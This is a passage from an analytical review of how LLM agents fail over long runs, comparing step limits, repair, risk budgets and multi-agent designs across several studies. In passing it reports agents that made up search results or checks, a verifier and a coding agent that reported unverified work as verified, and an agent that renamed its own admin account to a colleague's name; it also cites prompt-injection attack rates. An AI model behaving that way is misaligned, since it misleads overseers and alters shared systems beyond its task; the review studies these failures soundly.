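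Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. Its average success rate would be about 50%, the same as if every task were a coin toss, but its results were consistent on about two-thirds of the tasks.

Zhao's remedy is to use the repeated runs. Two runs of the same task share its difficulty, so how often both succeed carries information that the single-run curve lacks. If S(t) is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length t, the chance that two both succeed is

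m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Running a task twice doubles the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, this is equivalent to a single run of a task twice as long. The mixed agent above succeeds twice in a row on 36% of 2.6-hour tasks, which is also its single-run success rate on 5.2-hour tasks, so the method correctly indicates a constant hazard. The matching task would be only 1.4 times as long if the hazard were rising with k = 2, and four times as long if it were falling with k = 0.5.

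The method assumes that runs of one task are independent given its difficulty, and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. It also assumes that METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or exclude don't depend on the results. Zhao also relies on the log-logistic shape of the single-run curve. Interpreting k as a change within a task requires a further assumption, that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't test this because they don't include the same task at two lengths.

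Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases. Across more than 600 combinations of model and data selection, no 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard, though Zhao does not take this as proof that the hazard never falls. The evidence for a rising hazard is stronger in the older release. Runs launched together might share faults, so Zhao compared runs from different batches, and the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, this was true for only three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models gave a clear result. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

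Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that for four runs in a row to all succeed half the time, tasks must be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. With a constant hazard, they would have to be four times shorter. This supports the same conclusion, but it relies on the same assumptions and much of the same data.

Even if k really is above 1, there would be two possible explanations. Errors might compound during a run, or a task's difficulty for an agent might grow faster than the time a person needs for it. These have different consequences for a step limit, because only the first concerns what happens as a run goes on. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though the author checked the proofs and results. The central formula is easy to verify by hand, but the data analysis would benefit from independent replication.

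The results undermine Ord's reason for changing his mind, but they don't show that his original view was right. A falling curve across tasks doesn't show whether the hazard within each task falls or stays constant. To find out, researchers need to run the same kind of task at several lengths and score each step.

### Experiments that count the steps

Sinha and colleagues built a simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so length is almost the only difficulty. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

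All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best performer in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately and did not penalise a model for starting from a wrong total, yet accuracy on individual turns still fell as the runs went on, so a constant p doesn't describe these models.

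To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and after many mistakes, a likely continuation may be another mistake.

The p^N formula counts a run as failed from its first mistake, so the relevant condition is the one with no errors in the record. In that condition, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard rose with length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. Their later decline came mostly from earlier errors, which can worsen a run that has already failed but can't explain its first mistake.

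Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning with that mode switched on, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without a reasoning mode. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words whose values a model could look up and add in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in every 10,000 additions. These are 2025 models, and each step is a single look-up and addition, far smaller than a tool call. Sinha and colleagues describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long work in realistic settings.

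In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks closer to an agent's work, over 10,664 runs. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and can find the next node only by calling a tool to inspect the current one. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with 2 hops. With 16 hops, the best success rate was 33%.

The hops are alike at every length, so differences in difficulty between short and long tasks are a less likely explanation here than in METR's data. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 hops. If the hazard were constant, it would succeed in 0.87² = 76% of runs with 16 hops, but it succeeded in only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, compared with the 45% expected under a constant hazard. These drops suggest a rising hazard for at least some models. The samples appear to be small, since every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth,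 and a few weaker models did better on longer chains than on shorter ones. Across all the tasks, Mittal found that a constant per-step rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Most of the rest showed a sudden drop after a stretch of near-perfect results.

As more direct evidence that the hazard rises, Mittal reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But a constant hazard would produce the same pattern, because the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered. If an agent has a 5% chance of its first error at each of 12 steps and never recovers, the share of correct steps falls from 88% in the first third to 58% in the last. To show that the hazard had risen, the measure would have to exclude every step after the first error.

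A comparison by Mittal is more useful for choosing what to limit. Mittal gave models the same operations either one per turn or all in a single turn, and success fell with length at about the same rate in both cases. Packing more work into each model call therefore greatly reduced the number of calls without removing the effect of length. When Mittal kept the turns but trimmed the record of earlier ones, success fell faster. This seems to conflict with what Sinha and colleagues found when they removed earlier turns, but trimming can discard both old mistakes and results that later steps need.

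Mittal's headline projection is not usable as it stands. The paper projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100 from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and "the geometric law". But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and at 100 steps the formula gives practically zero. No other single per-step reliability fits these projections, since 42% at 8 steps requires 0.90 and 24% at 100 steps requires 0.986.

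Mittal may have applied the formula to each pair of model and task separately and then averaged the results, although the paper describes no such step. A few easy pairs with near-perfect reliability would then keep the average high at 100 steps, while most of the others fell to nearly zero. The 24% would then be an average of very different success rates, and a developer could not use it to predict how any one agent would perform.

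### When errors come together

The remaining assumption is that errors are independent. Khanal and colleagues argue that errors are positively correlated, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and that this makes long runs fail faster than p^N. But in a two-step example, positive correlation leaves more runs free of error. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of error. In 100 runs with independent errors, 81 have no error, 18 have one and 1 has two. If the errors are perfectly correlated, 90 runs have no error and 10 have two. Both cases have 20 errors in total, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs.

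For two steps this always holds. With an error rate of ε at each step and a covariance of c between the errors, the chance of an error-free run is

(1 − ε)² + c

and a positive c can only raise it. The appendix to *Beyond pass@1* derives an upper bound that moves in the opposite direction. For the perfectly correlated case, it allows at most 75% of runs to be free of error, when the true figure is 90%. The derivation correctly shows that correlation increases the variance in the number of errors. But the extra variance comes from more runs with many errors and more with none.

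With three or more steps, the correlation between pairs of steps isn't enough to determine whether more runs will be error-free than if errors were independent. For example, 1,000 runs of three steps might include 11 that go wrong at every step, 267 that go wrong at exactly one (89 for each step), and 722 with no error. Each step fails in 100 runs. Any two steps fail together in 11 runs, compared with 10 under independence, so the errors are positively correlated. Yet independence would leave slightly more runs without an error, 729 instead of 722.

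That pattern is contrived, and the more plausible sources of correlation make error-free runs more likely. If some runs start with a clear request and others with a muddled one, errors will cluster in the second group. Suppose half of all runs never make an error and the other half have a 2% chance of error at each step. The average error rate at the start is 1%, but 57% of runs are still free of error after 100 steps, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% chance of error at each step.

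An agent that stays confused makes more mistakes in total and is less likely to recover. But p^N is already the chance of success with no recovery, so persistent confusion can't push success below it. Success falls faster than p^N only if the chance of a first error rises as the run goes on, as it did for the smaller models in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

The data in *Beyond pass@1* don't show a general pattern of faster failure either. On average, the ten models succeeded on 76% of short tasks (up to 5 human minutes), 60% of medium ones, 51% of long ones and 52% of very long ones (two hours or more). Khanal and colleagues treat long tasks as about four times the length of short ones and point to Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 76% of short tasks but only 22% of long ones, where the formula predicts 0.758⁴ = 33%. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same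 calculation predicts. On medium tasks, at twice the length of short ones, six did worse than predicted, two of them by less than two percentage points.

These comparisons are rough because the longer tasks are different tasks, and the factors of two and four don't suit all of them. Khanal and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 failed before finishing the first part of a task in 2% of short runs and 11% of very long ones. They call this a sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the first part of a long task is harder.

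They also recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. But 93% is the chance of completing a single part. If a task were split into four independent parts, all four would succeed about 75% of the time, which is lower than the 80% rate for the undivided task.

Splitting a task helps if something checks each part before the next begins. With p = 0.99 and a perfect check at the end of each attempt, an agent that has to repeat a whole 100-step task after any error needs about 273 steps on average to complete it. With a perfect check after every ten steps, it repeats only the faulty part and needs about 111. An imperfect check would save less, because any mistake it missed would carry into later parts.

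## Ninety-five failed runs: where the errors entered

A step limit can only prevent mistakes that would have come after it, so it matters where in a run the fatal mistake happened. Success rates on long and short tasks don't show this. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the fatal mistake in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to its origin.

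### The runs and their annotator

Of the 95 failed runs, 88 come from Who&When and 7 from MAD, a set of logs from several agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compiled Who&When from 184 failures on two sets of real-world questions. Of the 184 failures, 58 are by Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator and four specialists, such as a web surfer and a coder. The other 126 are by teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled for each question, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

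Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the Who&When failures. For each run they named the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, annotate the runs, using a separate instance for each. Following a written protocol, each instance read the whole log and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It also recorded where the failure became visible, whether anything in the log contradicted the error, and which controls could have caught it. Every recorded step includes a reference to its place in the log, so readers can check it. But no people annotated the same runs under this protocol, so there is no measure of how far a person would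 agree with Claude.

The nearest substitute is a comparison with the experts' labels, which were not used in the annotation. The step Claude marked as the error's origin matched the experts' decisive error exactly in 40 of the 88 runs and was within one step of it in 52. Agreement within one step was 66% for the CaptainAgent runs and 45% for the Magentic-One runs. The Magentic-One result is more impressive because those runs were longer, with a median of 33 steps compared with 9 for CaptainAgent. Two people picking steps at random would land within one step of each other about 9% of the time in a 33-step run and 31% in a 9-step run.

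In 37 runs, Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the experts did, by a median of three steps. Wang and colleagues consider this compatible with the experts' labels, since a wrong assumption may enter a plan before an agent acts on it. But Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run, so a fatal flaw in the plan should count. In practice, their experts looked for the most severe mistake, which may explain the gap. Claude may also have sometimes blamed a harmless flaw.

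The sample has other limits. The annotation covered 96 of 203 available logs, chosen in batches and not at random, and one of the 96 had a correct answer. Wang and colleagues also dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, so the longest runs are missing. Most importantly, the sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents make errors, or how often they repair them and go on to succeed.

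### Early errors and unused evidence

In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126 steps. A step limit would therefore have had to stop the runs less than a fifth of the way through to come before half of these errors.

In most of the sample, the error came very early. In a nine-step run, the 18% mark falls at the second step. In ten of the CaptainAgent runs, the error came before any real work began, when the manager gave its team a garbled version of the question or a different question.

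Two things lower the figure. The protocol uses the earliest fault in each run, even when there are several. Failing also lengthens many runs, so the error comes earlier as a percentage of the run. For example, a mistake at step 6 of a 20-step task comes 30% of the way through, but if the agent then repeats itself until step 60, the same mistake comes at 10%.

The most common error, found in 40 of the 95 runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 25, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed. Ten runs went wrong when an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. Faulty tools, bad hand-offs and defective instructions caused most of the rest.

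In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had the evidence and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar lapse in a published log of a coding team working on Matplotlib, a plotting library. One agent ran a test that opened a window for a person to operate, so the test showed nothing about the bug. The agent still reported that the fix worked, adding at the end that its output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results and closed the task.

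The 88% figure covers only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Agents that notice the evidence and correct themselves often succeed, and those runs are excluded. Selection also affects another finding. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, but no response fully removed the error. That last result is nearly true by definition, because the protocol selects a fault whose consequences lasted until the end of the run. In the logs, an agent typically noticed that it was in a loop and changed its next action, but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

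Claude judged that returning the agent to its saved state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. In the last four, the error had spread to state shared with other agents. Even in those 35 runs, something would first have had to detect the error and identify where it began.

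Claude also judged that a rule for ending stalled runs, the control closest to a step limit, would have caught the problem in 38 runs and been the most direct remedy in 14. These figures are estimates, because nobody has rerun the agents with any of these controls. They are plausible, since 72 of the 95 runs ended with a wrong answer, often in few steps, and only 23 ended without any answer.

Some of those wrong answers came from the software surrounding the agents. A text search of all 184 Who&When logs found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a call by the orchestrator and crashed the run. In 25 of these, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Software that forces an answer at a step limit could cause the same confusion unless it marks the answer as incomplete.

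### The renamed account

In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the sample provides almost no evidence about lasting damage. Wang and colleagues take their main example of damage from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), in which Xu, Song and colleagues built a simulated software company with working internal websites and language models playing the agent's colleagues. In one task, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server.

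The agent, which used Amazon's Nova Pro model, was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page with its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed at two web addresses and ran two searches, but none of these attempts succeeded. It then opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

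For the remaining 81 turns, the agent answered every prompt to continue by saying it was waiting for Alex Turner. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and the account still had its new name. Xu and colleagues say the agent renamed another user, but Wang and colleagues conclude from the released log that it renamed its own account.

The run had 98 actions, so the message to Mike Chen went out at about the seventeenth. A limit of 25 actions would have cut about three-quarters of the run without losing anything of value. Neither that limit nor the 10-turn default in OpenAI's kit would have prevented the renaming, which was complete by about the ninth browser action. A limit of eight might have prevented it, but the best model that Xu and colleagues tested needed an average of 27 model calls per task.

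Wang and colleagues propose three controls for this run. A rule could forbid changes to the user directory, since the task only requires reading it. A check could compare the name in a message with its recipient. A stall rule could trigger a request for help after a few identical reports of waiting, which would end the run at about action 20 without restricting longer runs that are making progress. Only the rule against directory changes would have prevented the renaming, and it does not depend on the number of steps.

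### Why repair matters more in long runs

Under the p^N formula, a run is lost at its first mistake. Wang and colleagues use a slightly more detailed model, in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated by an error with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

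A contaminated run eventually leaves that state by repair or by failure. The chance that failure comes first is

b / (r + b)

When errors are rare and repairs fairly quick, the chance of failure per step is therefore roughly

q × b / (r + b)

Wang and colleagues use q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration. With r = 0.25, one error in six is fatal, and the long-run failure rate is about 0.5% per step. With r = 0, every error is eventually fatal. The table shows the share of runs that have not failed after a given number of steps.

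| Chance of repair per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 11% | under 1% |
| 10% | 88% | 44% | 18% |
| 25% | 92% | 64% | 40% |

Repair makes a modest difference over 20 steps, but over 200 steps a run is almost certain to fail without it and has a fair chance of surviving with it. Only about 5% of runs get through 100 steps without any error, whatever the repair rate, so most of the surviving runs in the bottom row had errors that were repaired. Without repair, an agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% to less than 0.6% per step to reach 64%.

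These parameters are invented, and we can't estimate real ones from failed runs alone. Repair rates probably also vary within a run. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent. With GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop might be because edits fail more often on harder files.

If the model is roughly right, longer runs with good checks can be safer than shorter ones without them. Rereading a file or rerunning a test takes steps, so a tight step limit may lead an agent to skip the checks that r depends on.

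### Failing runs grow longer

Long runs often fail, but repeated failures can also lengthen a run. Wang and colleagues note that they can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty. They annotated 95 failed runs and found repeated steps in 33.

Suppose 100 runs attempt a task that needs 20 steps. Sixty succeed in 20 steps. The other forty make an error at step 5, fall into a loop and continue until a limit stops them at step 80. Only the long runs fail, but their length didn't cause the failures. Lowering the limit to 40 would save 1,600 steps and leave the success rate at 60%. But if ten of the forty instead recovered and finished at step 50, the lower limit would reduce the success rate from 70% to 60%.

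A weak agent can have long runs or short ones, depending on how it behaves once it is in trouble. In TheAgentCompany, every model attempted the same 175 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of them with an average of 27 model calls, while Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 11.4% with an average of 40. Xu and colleagues found in the logs that Flash sometimes got stuck in loops or explored aimlessly. GPT-4o completed 8.6% but averaged only 15 calls, apparently because it was better at giving up on tasks it could not do.

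If runs of more than 50 steps nearly always fail, a developer can reasonably stop runs at 50 steps and investigate, but can't conclude that shorter runs would have succeeded. To find that out, the developer has to run the same tasks with different limits and count how many the agent completes.

### Limiting changes or risk instead

The renamed-account run had 98 actions but only two changes to outside systems, the new name and the misdirected message. A limit on such changes would have to allow at least one, because the task requires a message. But the renaming came first, so a limit of one would have let the agent rename the account and then stopped it from asking anyone for help. A useful limit has to treat a change to the user directory differently from a chat message.

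Changes are also hard to count because an agent may not know whether its last attempt went through. Wang and colleagues cite the LIMBO benchmark, where in 56% to 74% of episodes leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress or that the system had delivered again. Putting a unique identifier on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give each run a risk budget of 20 points and deduct a risk score for every action. Fixed rules determine part of the score. An action starts at 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points depending on whether the rules class it as low, medium, high or critical risk. The software multiplies this by 0.8 if the action only reads data and by 2.2 if it is irreversible, and increases it further for personal data and outside recipients. A language model gives a second score based on the context, and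 the software combines the two.

Before each action, the software generates 200 possible outputs for it and scores them all. It then takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%, with the most weight on the highest costs, because an ordinary average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless outcomes. The action may go ahead if

risk of the next action ≤ 20 − cost of the actions so far

If the risk is too high, the software rejects the action and prompts the agent for another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the run with a safe fallback reply.

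In the refund workflow, the rules alone would assign 0.4 points to each call to a tool named "lookup_order", so fifty lookups would use up the budget. Each call to "issue_refund", an irreversible tool whose name matches none of the published danger words, would add 4.4 points. Three lookups and three refunds would total 14.4 points, so this budget would not stop the looped workflow from paying a customer three times. If the refund tool were named "send_payment", it would match two danger words, and each call would add at least 26.4 points, more than the whole budget. The language model's score may correct for this, but a developer would need to check the points assigned to each tool.

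Pan and colleagues tested the method mainly against deliberate attacks. On Agent Security Bench, averaged over four models, it reduced the success rate of instructions planted in the user's request from 77% to 45%. For instructions hidden in material the agent retrieves, the rate fell from 49% to 30%, a relative reduction of 39%, although the figure given in the paper's text is 70%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before but used 2.3 times as much computation.

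It is less clear that sharing the budget across steps caused the improvement. When Pan and colleagues removed the budget, attacks succeeded more often than in any other variant. But for one model, Llama3-70B, the success rates then exactly matched those of an agent with no defence, which suggests that the change switched the defence off. A more informative comparison would keep the same scores and give each step its own fixed threshold. In a related test, removing the modelling of how risk carries over from one action to the next raised the success rate of the first kind of attack from 45% to 57%, so the history of a run probably matters.

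The paper's false positive rate does not show how much legitimate work the budget blocks. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo, another security test, the paper reports a rate of 37%, which is exactly the share of tasks the agent did not complete. By the same measure, an agent with no defence has a false positive rate of 43%, even though it has nothing that could raise an alarm.

The method might also have trouble with a mistake like the renamed account. Its rules check tool names and arguments for danger words, but that agent changed the directory through a web page, where the decisive action may be just a button click. The language model would have to infer from the context that this click changed someone's identity in a shared system. If it scored the click as routine, the agent would still have had most of its budget left when it began to wait.

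## Chains, teams and loops compared on the same tasks

Branches add risks that extra steps alone do not, but some parallel branches make a workflow more reliable. The case for limiting branches therefore differs from the case for limiting steps.

### How branches cause and prevent failures

The simplest risk is choosing the wrong route. Suppose the refund workflow routes 95% of requests correctly and completes each of its other four steps correctly 99% of the time. It then handles about 91% of requests correctly (0.95 × 0.99⁴). In more than half of the failures, the only error is the wrong route. For example, a customer who is owed a refund might get a well-written refusal.

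Parallel branches can also fail where they merge. One agent might read the courier's record and report that a toaster arrived, while another reads the customer's messages and reports that it didn't. The step that combines the reports may drop one, or pass on both without flagging the conflict. Two branches can also write to the same record, so that the later write erases the earlier one. A pre-run check can find some merging defects, but not a disagreement about facts. Branches also multiply the paths to test, as in the looped refund workflow, which had 39.

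Parallel branches can raise or lower the chance of success, depending on how many of them must succeed. Suppose five branches each independently succeed 90% of the time. If the task needs all five, it succeeds 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. If any one is enough, the task fails only when all five fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999% of the time. Reaching 99.999% requires a way to recognise a correct result, such as tests for code. If the software picks one of the five results at random, it succeeds 90% of the time. A majority vote succeeds 99.1% of the time without a way to check results, as long as correct answers match each other.

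Independence is a strong assumption, because agents with the same model and prompt can misread a request in the same way. In the right-hand column of the table, all five branches misread the same 5% of requests, though each branch still succeeds 90% of the time overall.

| What the task needs | Independent failures | Shared misreading of 5% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| All five branches | 59% | 72% |
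| A majority | 99.1% | 95% |
| Any one, if a correct result can be recognised | 99.999% | 95% |

Shared errors help when a task needs every branch to succeed, just as correlated errors can help a run that needs every step to succeed. But they also limit how much spare branches can help, and adding more branches doesn't raise that limit.

Extra branches are also safe only if they propose actions rather than carry them out. For example, five agents can each recommend how to handle a refund request, but if each one carries out its own recommendation, the customer may get five refunds.

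Each extra dependency between subtasks also lowers the expected number completed, according to a theorem stated by Niu and colleagues, who built Flow. Suppose four subtasks, A to D, each fail 10% of the time, and none can finish unless the subtasks it waits for have finished. If C waits for A and B, and the others wait for nothing, the workflow completes 3.43 subtasks on average. If D also waits for C, the average drops to 3.19.

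On this reading, though, the theorem is too strong. Making D wait directly for A and B as well changes nothing, since D already needs C, and C needs both. A limit on connections would therefore penalise some harmless ones. The theorem also leaves out the purpose of each dependency. D might check C's work, and that check would be worth waiting for.

### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. The revised version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and one of five arrangements:

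- A single agent works in one loop.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the work among three sub-agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the sub-agents exchange some messages directly.

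The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were from the same generation as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average success rates across models for three of the arrangements.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
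| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Teams did much better than single agents on financial analysis and much worse on crafting. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office work (66%) and web research (35%). The figures for software and command-line tasks are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

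A possible explanation appears in the records of individual runs. To craft a stone wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall, which took three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the look-up was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work. A question about a merger divides more naturally, because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can examine the effects on operations, all without waiting for each other.

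Judging by the settings in their appendix, Kim and colleagues seem to have given teams a larger computing budget than single agents, although they describe the budgets as matched. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while the three sub-agents in a centralised team could take 3 each in each of 5 rounds, or 45 in all. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 turns, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The single agents' average was close enough to their cap that the cap probably cut off some runs, so part of the teams' gain on financial analysis may come from the larger allowance rather than from teamwork. The teams' loss on crafting is more convincing because they did worse despite being allowed more work.

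Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but independent teams actually failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Single agents failed on about half of the tasks, so no arrangement could have failed much more than twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both amplification figures alongside a theorem that shows the same problem. If a task fails whenever any of n agents makes an error that nobody catches, a team fails at most n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had three agents, so by this theorem they could fail at most three times as often.

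Kim and colleagues define the larger figures as the extra work caused by coordination failures. They estimated this work from the tokens in the records. This definition is also hard to interpret, because independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. In their statistical model, the amplification figures had no significant effect on success once other measures were included. But the model could hardly have separated the measures' effects, since each measure has only one value per arrangement.

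Figures for specific errors are better evidence that a coordinator catches mistakes. The rate at which agents failed to use facts established earlier was 8% in centralised teams and 24% in independent ones, against a baseline of 16% to 25%. Contradictions fell to 9% in centralised teams, from a baseline of 12% to 19%. More communication did not always help, as hybrid teams had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. Although centralised teams made fewer of these errors, they clearly beat the single agent on only one of the six sets of tasks.

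Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks, and they call this their most robust finding. Their own stricter test, which accounts for having only six sets of tasks, doesn't support it. In that test, success is still higher overall where a single agent does well, as expected, but the decline in benefit from extra agents is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The threshold did match the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But with 20 tasks each, some single agents will have scored low by chance, which makes any team look helpful.

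There is also little evidence for a fixed cap on the number of agents. In a test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while a decentralised team using Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Teams can still help better models, at least in web research. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%, though choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results overstates the gains. Kim and colleagues' formula for choosing an arrangement selected the hybrid team for all three newer models they tried, but the hybrid was never the best.

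### Going back to an earlier subtask

Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, studied a different kind of branching, in which only one subtask runs at a time but the workflow can return to earlier ones. They compared three designs. The simplest is a single agent in a loop, with no explicit subtasks. The second is a dependency graph with no cycles between subtasks, so the agent can retry the current subtask or move forward but can't go back. The third and most flexible can move from any subtask to any other, and a router model picks the next one using written criteria.

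That last design is about as branched as a workflow can be. With six subtasks it has 36 edges, counting one from each subtask to itself, so its cyclomatic complexity is 36 − 6 + 2 = 32, compared with 1 for an unbranched chain. Gharzeddine and Saab chose it to see the benefits and drawbacks of unlimited freedom to return to earlier subtasks, and do not recommend it for general use. They tested one version with a separate graph for each task and another with a single general graph for each set of tasks.

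The tasks were crafting puzzles at three depths (TextCraft), household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld) and financial questions like those Kim and colleagues used. Within each set of tasks, all the designs had the same cap on tool calls. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards. Gharzeddine and Saab chose it so that the design could affect the results. The table shows success rates, with the average number of tool calls in successful runs in brackets.

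| Tasks | Single loop | Graph without returns | Returns, graph per task | Returns, general graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, depth 2 | 94% (7) | 88% (12) | 85% (11) | 94% (9) |
| Crafting, depth 3 | 83% (16) | 61% (26) | 50% (22) | 72% (22) |
| Crafting, depth 4 | 45% (23) | 36% (63) | 15% (69) | 36% (69) |
| Household chores | 34% (13) | 44% (35) | 58% (30) | 57% (29) |
| Financial questions | 12% (3) | 11% (3) | 14% (5) | 15% (6) |

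The single loop was best or tied for best on crafting, where the recipe fixes the order of the work. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' PlanCraft results. Returning to earlier steps helped with chores, where an agent may look for a mug in the wrong cupboard and have to search again. On the financial questions, the differences are too small to be meaningful because the test had only 35 questions. Kim and colleagues found a large gain on such questions, but their agents worked in parallel with a larger allowance. Here each design had the same cap of 20 tool calls, and a freer choice of route made little difference. The models here were also much weaker, so the comparison is only suggestive.

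Forbidding retries in the dependency graph lowered success on depth-3 crafting from 61% to 18%, but raised it on chores from 44% to 52%, not far below the 58% for the most flexible design. Perhaps agents that could retry used up their 75 tool calls repeating a subtask in the wrong place. The advantage of going back on chores therefore depends a good deal on which alternative it is measured against.

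The graphs with returns also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single loop on chores that both designs completed.

Gharzeddine and Saab's results also show how much poor routing can lower success rates. In runs where the planner had summaries of earlier successes, they switched only the router to a stronger model, GPT-5 mini. The general graph's success rate rose from 70% to 91% on depth-3 crafting and from 49% to 85% on depth 4, which had only 11 tasks. The router also keeps the run's working notes, so better notes may explain part of the gain.

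To test recovery, Gharzeddine and Saab overrode the router half the time and sent the run to a different subtask chosen at random. With the general graph, crafting runs at depth 2 kept 96% of their normal success rate and needed 1.2 more tool calls, while those at depth 3 kept 94% and needed 3.4 more. With a graph drawn up for each task, crafting runs kept only 59% at depth 2 and 34% at depth 3, where successful runs needed 12.3 more calls. On chores, runs kept 87% of their normal success rate with the per-task graphs and 77% with the general graph.

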